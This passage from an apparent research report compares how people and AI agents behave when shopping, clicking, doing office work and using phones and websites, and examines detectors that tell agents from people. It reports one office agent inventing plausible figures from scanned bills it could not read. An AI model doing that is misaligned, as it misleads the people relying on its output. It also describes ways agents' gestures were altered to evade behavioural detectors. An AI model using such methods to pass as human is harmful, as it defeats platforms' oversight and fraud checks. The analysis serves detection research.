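Edit distance compares whole sessions by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. The simulator's own session needs three edits: inserting the misspelled search, swapping the black charger for the white one, and swapping the purchase for closing the window. Dividing by the length of the longer session gives a similarity of 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If the log recorded only the kind of action, without search terms or products, two edits would be enough and the similarity would be 0.6.

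Researchers can also compare overall distributions, such as how often people and simulators search, filter or buy over thousands of sessions. By this measure, a simulator that buys where the real shopper left isn't necessarily wrong, because it may leave in another session where the real shopper bought, and the two can cancel out in the totals.

A judge would see nothing odd in the simulator's session, since plenty of people search once, read some reviews and buy. But the simulator wrongly predicted what this particular shopper would do.

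### Where the 11.9% comes from

*SimPersona* (Zanjani Foumani, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the best prompted shopping agents reproduce only 11.9% of real buyers' actions. The figure comes from *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 11.86% without any training on shopping data. At each step, the model received the page as simplified code and the shopper's real actions so far. It then had to predict the shopper's next action, which could be clicking something, typing a search or leaving. A prediction counted only if the kind of action, its target and any search text matched exactly.

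Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored slightly lower, at 11.69%, and a small model trained on real sessions reached 17.26%. Scores were higher on a second dataset, from 51 shoppers, so the 11.9% is not a fixed limit. GPT-4.1 scored 21.28% there without such training, and the trained small model scored 35.14%.

People searched 2.82 times per session on average and seldom used filters, whereas the prompted models stuck with their first search, filtered a lot and bought too often. One shopper searched for "tee conector", then corrected the spelling to "tee connector". The trained model predicted the correction, but Claude clicked on a product. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) describes a similar case in which most of the newer models wrongly predicted that a shopper would add a product to the basket.

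It's hard to judge how poor a score of 11.9% is, because nobody knows what a perfect simulator would get. The models didn't see the product photos that the shoppers saw, and the researchers didn't measure how well one person could predict another's clicks.

Next-action accuracy can give a faithful simulator a lower score than one that always takes the most common action. Suppose that, in some situation, 50% of shoppers search again, 30% open the first product and 20% leave. A simulator that acts in the same proportions will match shoppers' actions 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). One that always searches again will match 50% of the time, but it will never buy anything or leave. In general, the faithful simulator scores the sum of the squared probabilities, which can't exceed the largest probability.

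### Whole sessions and whole shops

*AlignUSER* (2026) scores exact matches, types of action and session outcomes separately, and its simulator outperformed earlier language-model simulators. But Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* that training a simulator to match each recorded action can produce strange sessions. For example, people scroll too far and scroll back, and a simulator that learns such accidents may still click far too rarely overall.

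Tang and colleagues therefore trained their simulator, RecVerse, on complete sessions. They rewarded it for clicking, adding to the basket and buying about as often as the real shopper, and for choosing similar kinds of product. The table compares it with three other simulators on data from an East Asian marketplace. Agent4Rec had only instructions, AlignUSER learned by imitation, and STA earned rewards for individual steps. The last two columns show, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much each simulator's choices overlapped with the products and product categories the real shopper chose.

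| Shopper | Click rate | Add-to-basket rate | Purchase rate | Product overlap | Category overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.5% | – | – |
| Agent4Rec | 23.4% | 55.1% | 31.0% | 10.7 | 46.8 |
| AlignUSER | 2.5% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 2.6 | 19.4 |
| STA | 8.8% | 15.6% | 4.6% | 4.3 | 23.1 |
| RecVerse | 7.8% | 20.0% | 4.9% | 7.2 | 32.6 |

Agent4Rec had the highest overlap, but mainly because it interacted with so many products that some were bound to match. AlignUSER was much too passive, although its designers might have got better results than Tang and colleagues, who ran it with a small model. All the trained simulators bought too little, whereas the prompted models discussed earlier bought too much.

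Tang and colleagues also asked people which of two sessions seemed more realistic. The judges chose the real session over STA's 98% of the time and over RecVerse's 74% of the time, giving Turing distances of 48 and 24 points. Yet STA was closer than RecVerse to the real click and add-to-basket rates, so a simulator can match average rates more closely while producing less convincing sessions.

A shop owner may only need simulated buyers to match real ones on average. *SimGym* (2026) used simulated buyers to compare versions of web pages in 20 shops, and the changes in their add-to-basket rates correlated highly with those among real buyers. SimPersona learns the mix of buyer types in each shop's traffic, and its simulated conversion rates showed 78% alignment with those of real buyers across 42 shops.

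The paper that reported the 11.9% figure had warned against using simulated shoppers to choose between two versions of a page, because small errors in behaviour could lead to the wrong choice. SimGym's result suggests that this danger is smaller than it seems, at least for large groups. If simulated shoppers are too eager to buy on both versions, much of the error cancels out in the comparison, but not if the new version appeals to them more than it does to people.

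*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* tried to match individuals by building "digital twins" of 40 people who had shopped with Amazon's assistant, Rufus. The twins reproduced people's decisions to buy or not with an F1 score of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but the similarity between the twins' and the people's sequences of actions was below 0.2. The F1 score may be less impressive than it looks, because a twin that always bought would also score 0.9 if 82% of the people bought something.

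### Where language models click

In a first-click test, participants see a picture of a web page and a task, such as activating a membership, and click once where they would start. In *What Would GPT Click*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) repeated 12 such studies, which had 3,431 participants and 45 tasks, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 in place of the participants. The models chose from a list of labelled areas because they couldn't locate points in the picture accurately.

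GPT-4.1 first received a description of the group of participants and estimated how many would click on each area. The area it predicted would get the most clicks matched people's most-clicked area in 71% of tasks, but its predicted distribution of clicks differed significantly from people's in 53%. Two random groups of people would be expected to differ significantly in only about 5%. Its predicted clicks covered an average of 5.4 areas per task, while people's clicks covered more than 9.

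When GPT-4.1 played the participants one at a time, each with an individual profile, nearly all of them clicked on the same area. The distribution of clicks differed from people's in 96% of tasks. Each simulated participant may have made a sensible choice, but as a group they showed almost no variety. GPT-5.2 with step-by-step reasoning produced slightly more variety, but its clicks did not match people's significantly better.

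The missing clicks matter because designers run these tests partly to find out where people go wrong. Some participants misunderstood a label or clicked on a banner that wasn't a link, and GPT-4.1 mostly didn't reproduce these mistakes. It also clicked on areas that few or no people had chosen. All three researchers work for UXtweak, whose research platform supplied the data, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Newer models might do better.

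### Falling for the same tricks

People and agents can make the same mistake for different reasons. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) tested how people and agents respond to manipulative designs, often called dark patterns, which a browser extension added to 55 real shopping and service websites. One page had a $99.99-a-year extra already selected, and another offered a choice between "I want no notification" and "I do not want no notification".

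Twenty-nine people and five agents worked through tasks from a set of 313. People avoided the manipulation 67.5% of the time, and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3%. The overall differences between people and agents were not significant, but each rate is based on roughly 300 results, so the margin of error on the difference between any two rates is about 7 or 8 points.

Two of the agents saw only screenshots. The other three, all versions of a system called Browser Use, also received information from the page's code. The table shows how often each group avoided the manipulation.

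| Design | People | Agents with screenshots only | Agents that also used page code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine types | 67.5% | 62–64% | 64–68% |
| Pop-up advert | 86% | 66% | 93–100% |
| Advert disguised as a button | 60% | 84% | 45–69% |
| Option selected in advance | 44% | 19–24% | 13–37% |

The recordings suggest why. Some pop-ups had a faint close button that was easy to miss on screen, but Browser Use found it in the code and drew a box around it. The same technique could backfire with disguised adverts, when the box enclosed the fake button but not the small word "Advertisement" beside it. Several people said they dismissed such things by reflex, without reading them. This works for pop-ups, but it doesn't help when the wording contains a double negative.

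These explanations are tentative, since each figure for a single design rests on about 30 tasks and no difference between people and agents on a single design was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, similar overall rates are weak evidence of a similar process. For example, making the close button easier to see might help people a great deal without helping Browser Use, and in that case a test on Browser Use alone would suggest that the change was pointless.

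### Office work: the same steps with different tools

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared how professionals and AI agents carried out 16 complete office tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a logo. For each task, the researchers hired three professionals, who could use any software they liked, and ran four agents: ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands.

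The raw logs were hard to compare because people took 981 actions per task and agents took 34, even after the researchers had merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls. So the researchers split each recording wherever the screen changed a lot, and a language model merged related pieces into named steps. For example, it combined "adjust column width" and "bold header row" into one formatting step. The model then matched the steps in each human recording with those in each agent recording, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

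People and agents shared 83.0% of their steps and almost always did them in the same order. Professionals who worked without AI shared 84.0% with one another, so by this measure the agents resembled people about as closely as people resembled each other. But the task determines much of the order, since anyone who has to analyse data and present the results will open the data first and make the slides last.

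The agents did those steps very differently, writing programs 93.8% of the time. A person might clean up a table in Excel and then build slides in PowerPoint, but an agent wrote code for both, and agents wrote code even for visual design. When Wang and colleagues compared the work one level deeper, the agents matched 34.9% of the finer steps taken by people who used programming tools, but only 7.1% of those taken by people who didn't.

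Some of the professionals also used AI. Those who used it for a particular step shared 76.8% of their steps with colleagues who worked without it, but those who handed over the entire task shared only 40.3%, because they spent their time checking and debugging what the AI had produced. By this measure, they worked less like the other professionals than the agents did. How the human comparison group works in a test of office work therefore depends on whether its members may use AI, and how they use it.

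An agent can also match a person's step without doing the work. One agent couldn't read the numbers in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percentage points lower than people's. On tasks where both succeeded, the agents took 88.3% less time.

### Four levels of behaviour

Comparing work at two levels of detail gives different answers. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents MAP, a system that labels each trace at four levels. The lowest level, operations, and the highest, goals, correspond to the raw inputs and goals described earlier. One of the two levels between them, functions and consequences, describes what an input does and what changes as a result, as when selecting a button closes a dialog box. The other, methods,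 describes procedures such as adding page numbers to a document, and MAP counts doing this through a menu or with a keyboard shortcut as the same method.

Fixed rules assign the operation and function labels, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, assigns the rest. Its labels for consequences, methods and parts of the interface matched a researcher's for 77% to 87% of actions, depending on the type of label.

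MAP then compares traces in three ways. Sequence similarity lines up two traces and measures the share of positions with the same label, which would be 40% for the two charger sessions. Pattern similarity compares how often runs of one, two or three labels occur, regardless of where they appear. Effort similarity compares the time and number of actions spent on each part of the work.

The researchers applied MAP to 30 desktop tasks carried out by eight sighted people, eight blind people and two versions of an agent. One version used a mouse and keyboard, and the other used a screen reader, which reads the contents of the screen aloud and takes keyboard commands. These are the pattern similarities, out of 100:

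| Comparison | Operations | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with one another | 86.2 | 76.8 |
| Mouse-and-keyboard agent with sighted people | 42.8 | 73.5 |
| Blind people with one another | 93.8 | 71.4 |
| Screen-reader agent with blind people | 88.7 | 70.7 |

Both agents' methods were almost as similar to people's as people's were to one another's. The mouse-and-keyboard agent's operations were only half as similar. The screen-reader agent's operations also seem to match those of blind people, but MAP labels all keyboard input as either "keypress" or "shortcut", without distinguishing individual keys. The agent used 102 different keys and shortcuts, while the blind participants used 225.

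The mouse-and-keyboard agent also typed for longer without interruption. When it stopped typing, it selected something next 86% of the time and moved around the interface first 2% of the time. Sighted people did each about equally often.

The agents made fewer corrections than people and skipped much of the help-seeking and recovery in the human traces, such as looking up instructions online or closing windows opened along the way. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues counted 86 different goals among sighted people and 45 for the corresponding agent. These totals exaggerate the gap, because eight people will come up with more side goals than one agent that apparently did each task once. A fairer measure is the number of goals per trace, which averaged 1.17 for the screen-reader agent and about 1.5 for people.

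An agent that makes no mistakes has nothing to recover from, which might explain some of the difference. This can't fully explain the difference for the screen-reader agent, because about a quarter of its traces didn't end with the final goal most common among people. The agents weren't simply careless either, since the mouse-and-keyboard agent checked its work more often than sighted people did.

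### People who use screen readers

MAP also shows how much human traces can differ from one another. The blind participants used only the keyboard, while pointing and clicking made up 58% of sighted participants' actions. Sighted participants mostly pressed keys to type, while blind participants mostly pressed them to move around the screen, so the same key often had a different purpose for each group.

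Blind participants needed about 2.9 times as many actions as sighted participants for the same tasks, and nearly all the extra actions went into navigation. They took 9.7 actions each time they navigated to something, compared with 1.3 for sighted participants, who could point at it. The two groups needed about the same number of actions to select an item or type text. About a fifth of blind participants' actions caused no recorded change in the interface, often because they were exploring what was there.

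Most of this difference disappears when methods are compared. Blind and sighted people had a pattern similarity of 72.5, about the same as within each group. The blind participants still varied a lot in how much effort a method took them. To convert a spreadsheet file, one pressed F12 to open the "save as" window and finished in 42 actions, while another went through the menu item by item and needed 100.

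A blind person who never moves a mouse and presses the tab key dozens of times in a row may look like a machine to a judge who has only seen sighted people's traces. Most of the web agents described earlier also used the keyboard more than the mouse, so a detector trained on raw input from sighted people alone could mistake blind people for agents, even when they do the task much as sighted people do.

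## Touch gestures on phones

Swipes on a touchscreen can reveal more about a user than mouse clicks can, because each swipe traces a whole path. In April 2026, Zhu and colleagues used such paths to build the "Turing Test on Screen", a behavioural test for phone agents. The judge is a detector that analyses only how the subject touched the screen, regardless of its goal.

### From an action to touch events

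A phone agent issues commands such as "swipe from this point to that one". The phone turns each command into a series of touch events representing a finger landing, moving through several positions and lifting off. Every event has coordinates and a time. The command doesn't specify the finger's speed or path, so the software that carries it out has to choose them.

An app receives the touch events but not the command that produced them. An agent can therefore choose the same action a person would and still be detectable from the way it swipes.

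Phones also contain motion sensors, which can register the small jolt when a finger lands. Zhu and colleagues recorded data from these sensors but left it out of their detectors, because touch data alone was enough to identify ordinary agents.

### A game between detector and agent

Zhu and colleagues describe the test as a game. After each action, the detector D gives the session so far a score between 0 (agent) and 1 (human). It tries to maximise

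average of log D over human sessions + average of log(1 − D) over agent sessions.

A detector that always answers 0.5 gets −log 4, or about −1.39. One that is always right and completely certain gets 0. The best achievable value is

−log 4 + 2 × JS,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between human and agent behaviour. Like the total variation distance, it is zero only when the two are identical.

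The agent tries to minimise

number of steps at which D is below a threshold − λ × task success.

The weight λ sets how much finishing the task counts relative to avoiding detection. If λ were zero, an agent could do very well by never touching the screen.

The experiments are simpler than this game because the agents didn't learn from the detectors' verdicts, and the trained detectors judged individual swipes instead of whole sessions. The benchmark also scores the two goals separately. One score is the detector's accuracy, where a value close to 0.5 counts as a pass against that detector. The other is the share of tasks the agent completes.

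### The people and agents in the data

Zhu and colleagues say they covered 21 apps but list only 20. The apps fall into five groups: social media, shopping, video, trip planning, and office and learning. The agents were UI-TARS, AgentCPM, AutoGLM and two versions of Mobile-Agent-E, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which are now old models.

The human participants were young men, young women, middle-aged people and elderly people. The young men made 63% of the human taps and swipes, while the elderly participants made only 161 of the 3,341 swipes. The paper doesn't give the number of people in each group, so those 161 swipes could come from very few people. The results also pool the four groups, so they don't show whether a detector would mistake older people for agents more often than younger ones.

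Everyone used the same model of phone, a Xiaomi Mi Max 2. This prevents a detector from telling people and agents apart by their hardware, but the results may not carry over to other phones.

For each swipe, the researchers calculated 24 features, such as its length, duration, speed and straightness. Most of these features come from *Touchalytics* (Frank, Biedert and colleagues, 2012), a study of how a phone could recognise its owner by touch. Frank and colleagues recorded 41 people reading articles and comparing pictures. Their classifiers had an error rate of about 13% with a single swipe and between 2% and 3% with 11 or 12 swipes, measured at the setting where they rejected the owner as often as they accepted a stranger.

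Fingertip contact area and pressure were among the most informative features in that study, but neither is among the 24 features in the phone benchmark. A real app might therefore have more information to use than the benchmark's detectors, although features that distinguish one person from another won't necessarily distinguish people from agents.

### How well the detectors did

Some of the detectors are rules that check one thing, such as the time between actions. Two others, a support vector machine (SVM) and XGBoost, are trained classifiers that combine all 24 features. The SVM fits a boundary between human and agent swipes, and XGBoost adds up the results of many small decision trees.

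The SVM distinguished unmodified agents from people with 98.2% to 98.9% accuracy, depending on the type of app, and XGBoost did so with 99.5% to 100%. The clearest difference was in the shape of the swipes, since the agents' were much straighter than people's. Timing also helped, partly because the agents paused while their models generated the next action. In every type of app, the best single feature alone gave at least 99.7% accuracy.

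Zhu and colleagues then altered the agents' gestures to make them look more human. The table shows each detector's accuracy before the changes, followed by its lowest accuracy against any altered version.

| Type of app | Best single feature | SVM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 99.7% → 71.9% | 98.2% → 87.5% | 100% → 94.5% |
| Shopping | 99.8% → 87.8% | 98.9% → 93.2% | 100% → 97.9% |
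| Video | 100% → 93.1% | 98.5% → 93.0% | 100% → 97.7% |
| Trip planning | 99.8% → 81.5% | 98.2% → 90.0% | 99.5% → 98.6% |
| Office and learning | 100% → 77.2% | 98.3% → 92.7% | 100% → 97.4% |

The paper claims that agents can achieve "high imitability", meaning a close resemblance to people, without sacrificing performance. The alterations made the agents harder to detect, but neither trained classifier fell below 87.5%, so the agents failed against both by the benchmark's own standard. The table can also make the agents look harder to detect than any single version was, because the lowest figures in a row can come from different versions.

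Sampling error can't explain the failure. The 87.5% could come from a test on as few as 88 swipes, but even then the 95% interval would run from about 79% to 93%. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't change the result either, because it shows only that certain detectors would do no better than guessing if the agents had unlimited data on human behaviour, which no real agent has.

The claim about performance also has problems. In trip planning, task success fell from 75% to 15% with one set of alterations, though those runs included only three of the five agents. With other alterations it rose, for example from 48% to 67% in social media. A more human-looking swipe shouldn't make an agent better at its task, so the increase may be due to chance. Some of the lowest detection figures come from recordings that the researchers altered afterwards, which can't show whether the agent would still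 have finished its task with those alterations.

### Why a pass must name its detector

In the social media results, the verdict depends heavily on the detector. Against one altered version of the agents, a check on a single feature was right 55% of the time, down from 99.7%, so the agents nearly passed it. But a check on the best of the 24 features was still right 83% of the time, the SVM 87.5% and XGBoost 97.7%.

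A classifier can do well even when every feature is weak. Suppose each of 24 features gives 60% accuracy on its own. If the features were independent and followed bell curves, a classifier that combined them would be correct about 89% of the time. Real features overlap, which reduces the gain. For example, a fast swipe scores high on several measures of speed. However, a classifier can also detect unusual combinations, such as a speed that would be normal for a long swipe but odd for a short one.

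Even the unmodified agents passed some of the weaker checks. In trip planning, one measure of speed distinguished them from people with only 50.2% accuracy, while XGBoost reached 99.5%.

One good detector is enough to show that agents and people behave differently, but if an agent passes, that shows only that one detector found no difference. A report of a pass should therefore state what data the detector had, how its designers trained it and how many actions the data covered, because agents are usually easier to detect from longer traces.

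When agents fail a test, the result also applies only to those agents. *ActReal* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that other detectors accepted the actions of a different set of altered agents as human 77.5% of the time.

### Should apps let agents in?

The benchmark grew out of a dispute about who may operate a phone app. In December 2025, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a phone whose built-in assistant, Doubao, could read the screen and tap buttons in other companies' apps. Some users soon couldn't log in to WeChat, China's main messaging app, and restrictions spread to the shopping app Taobao and the payment app Alipay. According to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), ByteDance stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and limited its use in financial and gaming apps. WeChat said it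 had taken no specific action and that the phone might have triggered its existing security controls.

Zhu and colleagues report that ByteDance defends the assistant as acting for a user who has authorised it. They add that blanket blocking often harms people who rely on an assistant for accessibility or to save time. They also defend publishing their work, arguing that click farms already disguise their bots in secret, so defenders need to know what to look for.

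*Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, explains why platforms might resist agents. Large platforms make money by showing advertisements to people. An agent that goes straight to the right product skips the advertisements, and its maker may end up deciding which shop gets the order. A platform can charge for access to its official software interface, but an agent can still use the same screen as everyone else. Lin and colleagues predict that platforms will try to disrupt such agents, though they don't endorse this. Their argument shows that platforms have a commercial motive, but not that this motive explains any particular block.

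The platforms also have a reason to know whether the user or an assistant is acting. Sacks (2026) reports in *China's Agentic AI Controversy* that banks couldn't tell the Doubao assistant's actions from the user's, which created openings for fraud. One user found their bank balance visible on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. An assistant that reads a chat also sees messages from people who never agreed to let it read them. Defenders of the phone replied that its rivals were mainly protecting their business.

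Chinese lawyers have since debated whether an AI assistant needs the app's permission as well as the user's. Ning (2026), in *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？*, describes a seminar at Fudan University where participants broadly agreed that apps shouldn't require separate permission for everyday errands, but accepted extra checks for payments and other sensitive transactions. The seminar also discussed a US case in which an appeals court lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity, whose browser assistant can shop on Amazon for its users. According to one speaker, the court treated the assistant as the user's tool in its reasoning.

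A gesture detector can't settle this dispute because, at best, it can show that software made a swipe, not whether that software was an assistant ordering dinner for its owner or a thief's program emptying an account. Zhu and colleagues themselves want platforms to distinguish helpful automation from abuse. But if agents passed as people, this would be harder, because platforms would no longer know which sessions were automated. The case for giving users' agents access is therefore stronger than the case for disguising them.

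ByteDance has moved towards asking developers for permission to automate their apps. Its second Doubao phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale in September 2026 with a protocol that lets them refuse. By mid-October, developers had refused automation of 151 apps, including 65 linked to WeChat's owner, Tencent, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone*. A day later, Huxiu's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026) put the number at 155. The refusals included the AI apps DeepSeek and Kimi, which suggests that the objections aren't confined to shops and banks.

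The NaviX Ultra uses official software interfaces where apps offer them and simulated taps elsewhere. Huxiu contrasts it with the STEPX Neo, a rival phone whose assistant uses only interfaces that apps have opened to it. Nearly a hundred companies agreed to work with the STEPX Neo, but they decide what its assistant can do. The delivery company Meituan, for example, lets the assistant arrange errands but not order food.

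Agents could also identify themselves. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, reports on a national framework that gives agents a declared identity. An app could then set rules for known agents without identifying them from the shape of their swipes, though it would still need to detect agents that don't declare themselves.

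## Browsing agents on an instrumented website

Website owners have the same problem as makers of phone apps, but their visitors mostly use a mouse and keyboard. For *FP-Agent*, researchers at the University of California, Davis, built a website that recorded typing, scrolling and pointing. Each visitor's copy of the site had its own random address. Any other address returned an error page, which kept stray web crawlers out of the data.

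### Three tasks, seven agents and 56 students

Visitors had three tasks:

- Book a flight from San Francisco to New York, using a form with a date picker and drop-down menus.
- Search a shop for keyboards, filter for those under $50 and put the first three in the basket.
- Read a forum thread about AI chatbots and post a summary of it.

The agents' instructions specified the flight number and even the seat, so the agents had few decisions to make. The study could therefore show a lot about how agents operate a website but little about what they would choose there.

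Five of the seven agents were commercial products: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Meta's Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open-source. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided equally among the tasks.

The human comparison group was 56 undergraduates from the researchers' university, who took part for extra credit and used their own computers. Each was supposed to do every task three times, which would make 504 sessions. The paper reports 546, so some students apparently did more.

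### The browser and the behaviour

A browser fingerprint is the combination of details a browser reveals to a website, such as screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. It describes the visitor's computer and software and is usually the same whether the visitor buys something or leaves at once. Behaviour is what the visitor does on the page.

The researchers turned each session into 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones. The behavioural features, 24 for the mouse, 16 for typing and 10 for scrolling, included how long each key stayed down, how sharply the pointer's path curved and how far the page scrolled at a time. Almost all of them describe raw input events, and none records such things as which product a shopper looked at first.

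The researchers then trained XGBoost, one of the classifiers in the phone benchmark, to sort sessions into eight groups, one for people and one for each of the seven agents. They trained it on 80% of the sessions and tested it on the rest. They scored it with F1, which is high only if the classifier finds most of the sessions in each group and is usually right when it assigns a session to that group.

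| Features | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Behaviour | 0.9993 | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

No student shared a browser fingerprint with an agent. The errors behind the 0.82 came from Atlas, Browser Use and Claude, which ran on the same laptop and had identical fingerprints there.

The clean separation between students and agents may not mean much either. The students used their own computers, while the agents ran on the researchers' machines or in the cloud, so a classifier could separate them just by recognising the machines. The phone benchmark avoided this by giving everyone the same model of phone. An agent working in its owner's browser would presumably have much the same fingerprint as the owner, so a website could tell them apart only by their behaviour.

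### How they typed, scrolled and pointed

The students left about an eighth of a second between keystrokes, with a lot of variation. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus left less than a hundredth of a second on average, and their gaps were much more regular. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, and Claude normally filled in a box without pressing any keys. When the instructions for the forum task said to type the reply, only Claude changed its method.

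When the classifier had both kinds of feature, the most useful behavioural one was whether the session included pasting. This feature would be less reliable on a real website, because people paste too.

The agents scrolled in jumps. The students scrolled more smoothly and usually for longer, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further than they did. The clearest difference was that the students' pointers moved continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked.

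Deletions were a poor way to tell the agents from the students. Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as the students did, but not to correct mistakes. Manus pressed it before filling in a box, perhaps to clear it. Skyvern typed some text, deleted all of it and typed something equivalent.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) compared people, agents and simpler rule-based bots on a test shopping site. People's visits had the most varied combinations of events, the bots' visits were generally the most repetitive, and the agents' visits were often in between.

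### The software between the model and the page

Many of these differences come largely from the control software that carries out the language model's commands, rather than from the model's decisions. The model issues a command such as "type this address in that box", and the control software turns it into events on the page. The software's developers chose whether the text would arrive as keystrokes or all at once.

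The researchers checked this in the source code of the two open-source agents. Skyvern's typing speed matched a fixed setting in its code, and its jumps down the page probably came from the default behaviour of Playwright, the automation library it uses. Browser Use changed the contents of form fields about twice as often as other agents during the flight booking because its code cleared each field before filling it.

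The browser itself can alter the trace. The delay between keystrokes in Browser Use's code was more than three times as long as the delay the website recorded. The researchers think the browser held some events back and then processed them in a burst.

*Whose Agent Are You?* reports different results for some of the same brands. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the pointer from one click to the next and entered text one character at a time. The two studies may have used different products or versions, so a claim such as "Claude doesn't move the mouse" may hold only for one product at a particular time.

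In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models with the same control software on Wikipedia and Amazon to isolate the model's effect on behaviour. A classifier given only the actions and their timing identified most of the models with an F1 above 0.7, and the easiest with 0.96. Random guessing would have scored about 0.07.

The models thus left recognisable traces of their own. But the classifier Lugoloobi and colleagues tested did little better than chance when the same models ran through a different control program. Training on data from both programs raised the average F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81.

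The most informative clues were timings, such as the wait before the first action. Some of the differences in timing could reflect server speed, since the researchers hosted some models themselves and reached others over the internet.

Lugoloobi and colleagues see this kind of identification mainly as a danger to the agents' users. If the operator of a malicious website can tell which model is visiting, they can try attacks known to work on it.

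### How far the result generalises

An F1 of 0.9994 corresponds to about one mistake in 1,500 test sessions, but only about 110 of those sessions were human. Even if the classifier got all of the human sessions right, it could still wrongly flag up to about 3% of human sessions in general. Where agents are rare, that rate would be enough for false alarms to outnumber correct detections. Nobody knows exactly how rare agents are, because bot-detection systems count only traffic that is declared as automated or matches a known pattern, as Fortune (2026) points out.

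The 3% also depends on the assumption that the human sessions were independent, but they weren't, because each student supplied about ten. The paper doesn't describe any step to keep all of a student's sessions in either the training or the test data, and a random 80/20 split would put sessions by nearly every student in both. The classifier could then do better on the test because it was trained on the same people's typing. The Navigation Turing Test avoided this problem by testing on players who were absent from the training data.

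The agents' sessions were even more alike, because each agent did the same task more than 300 times with the same instructions. The test therefore measured how well the classifier recognised repetitions of the sessions in its training data.

That probably didn't cause the difference between students and agents. A new student would also move the pointer continuously, and probably wouldn't type with gaps as short and regular as the agents'. But undergraduates at one university are a narrow sample, and a blind person who uses a screen reader and never touches the mouse might behave quite differently.

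The researchers tested one kind of generalisation directly by training the classifier on two tasks and testing it on the third.

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

F1 from behaviour alone was much lower on an unfamiliar task. Because F1 is averaged over all eight groups, it doesn't show how many errors involved people and how many confused one agent with another. Adding the browser features recovered most of the lost F1, but the same computers appeared in all three tasks, so these features might help less with new computers.

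A website owner could avoid the problem by training a detector on the site's own pages, but the detector would need new recordings when the site or the agents changed. The researchers fixed the versions of the two open-source agents but couldn't do so for the commercial ones, and ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint changed during the study.

An unfamiliar agent is even harder to identify. The classifier has only eight labels, so it must classify a new agent as human or as one of the seven agents it was trained on, and the researchers didn't test which label it would assign. Lugoloobi and colleagues did test whether a classifier could detect that a model was new, and it usually did slightly better than chance. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify in one of the four sets of tasks, but in three of them the classifier did worse than chance at detecting that it was new.

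Speed also matters if a website's operator wants to act during the visit. With behavioural features alone, the classifier kept improving for about three minutes, by which time most agents had usually finished the task. With both kinds of feature, it levelled off after about one minute.

The agents in *FP-Agent* weren't trying to pass as people. In November 2026, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that an altered agent could pass released detectors. That result alone did not show that the agent behaved like a person.

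### Commercial detectors

The Davis researchers also turned on the AI-bot controls in the free plan of Cloudflare, a website security company, and sent the seven agents back to the site. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, and the other six completed their tasks. The researchers' own classifier recognised all seven.

Cloudflare may not have used behaviour to catch Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots and had probably identified itself. The comparison also favours the researchers' classifier, which, unlike Cloudflare's controls, was trained on hundreds of visits by each of these agents to the same website. The researchers also didn't test Cloudflare's paid services. Still, the result gives website owners reason to doubt that a switch labelled "Block AI Bots" will stop agents like these.

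Companies that sell detectors also publish comparisons. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five services, including the company's own Proof of Human. For each service, three kinds of bot did five tasks ten times each, making 150 sessions. The tasks included filling in a sign-up form and writing a product review. Proof of Human caught the most, at about 87%, and the weakest service caught 33%.

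If the 150 sessions were independent, the 95% interval for Proof of Human would be about 80% to 91%. But a simple script may behave almost identically every time it fills in the same form. If all ten trials of each combination had the same outcome, there would be only 15 independent results, and the interval would be about 60% to 98%. The overall figure also mixes AI agents with traditional scripts, so it isn't a detection rate for agents alone.

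A larger problem is that Roundtable didn't measure how often each service flagged real people, so a service that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. The company acknowledges this, and also that its result for hCaptcha, a competitor, is an upper bound, because it counted an agent as caught if hCaptcha presented a puzzle and the agent didn't solve it. Many agents refused to try, but most of those that tried could easily solve the puzzles.

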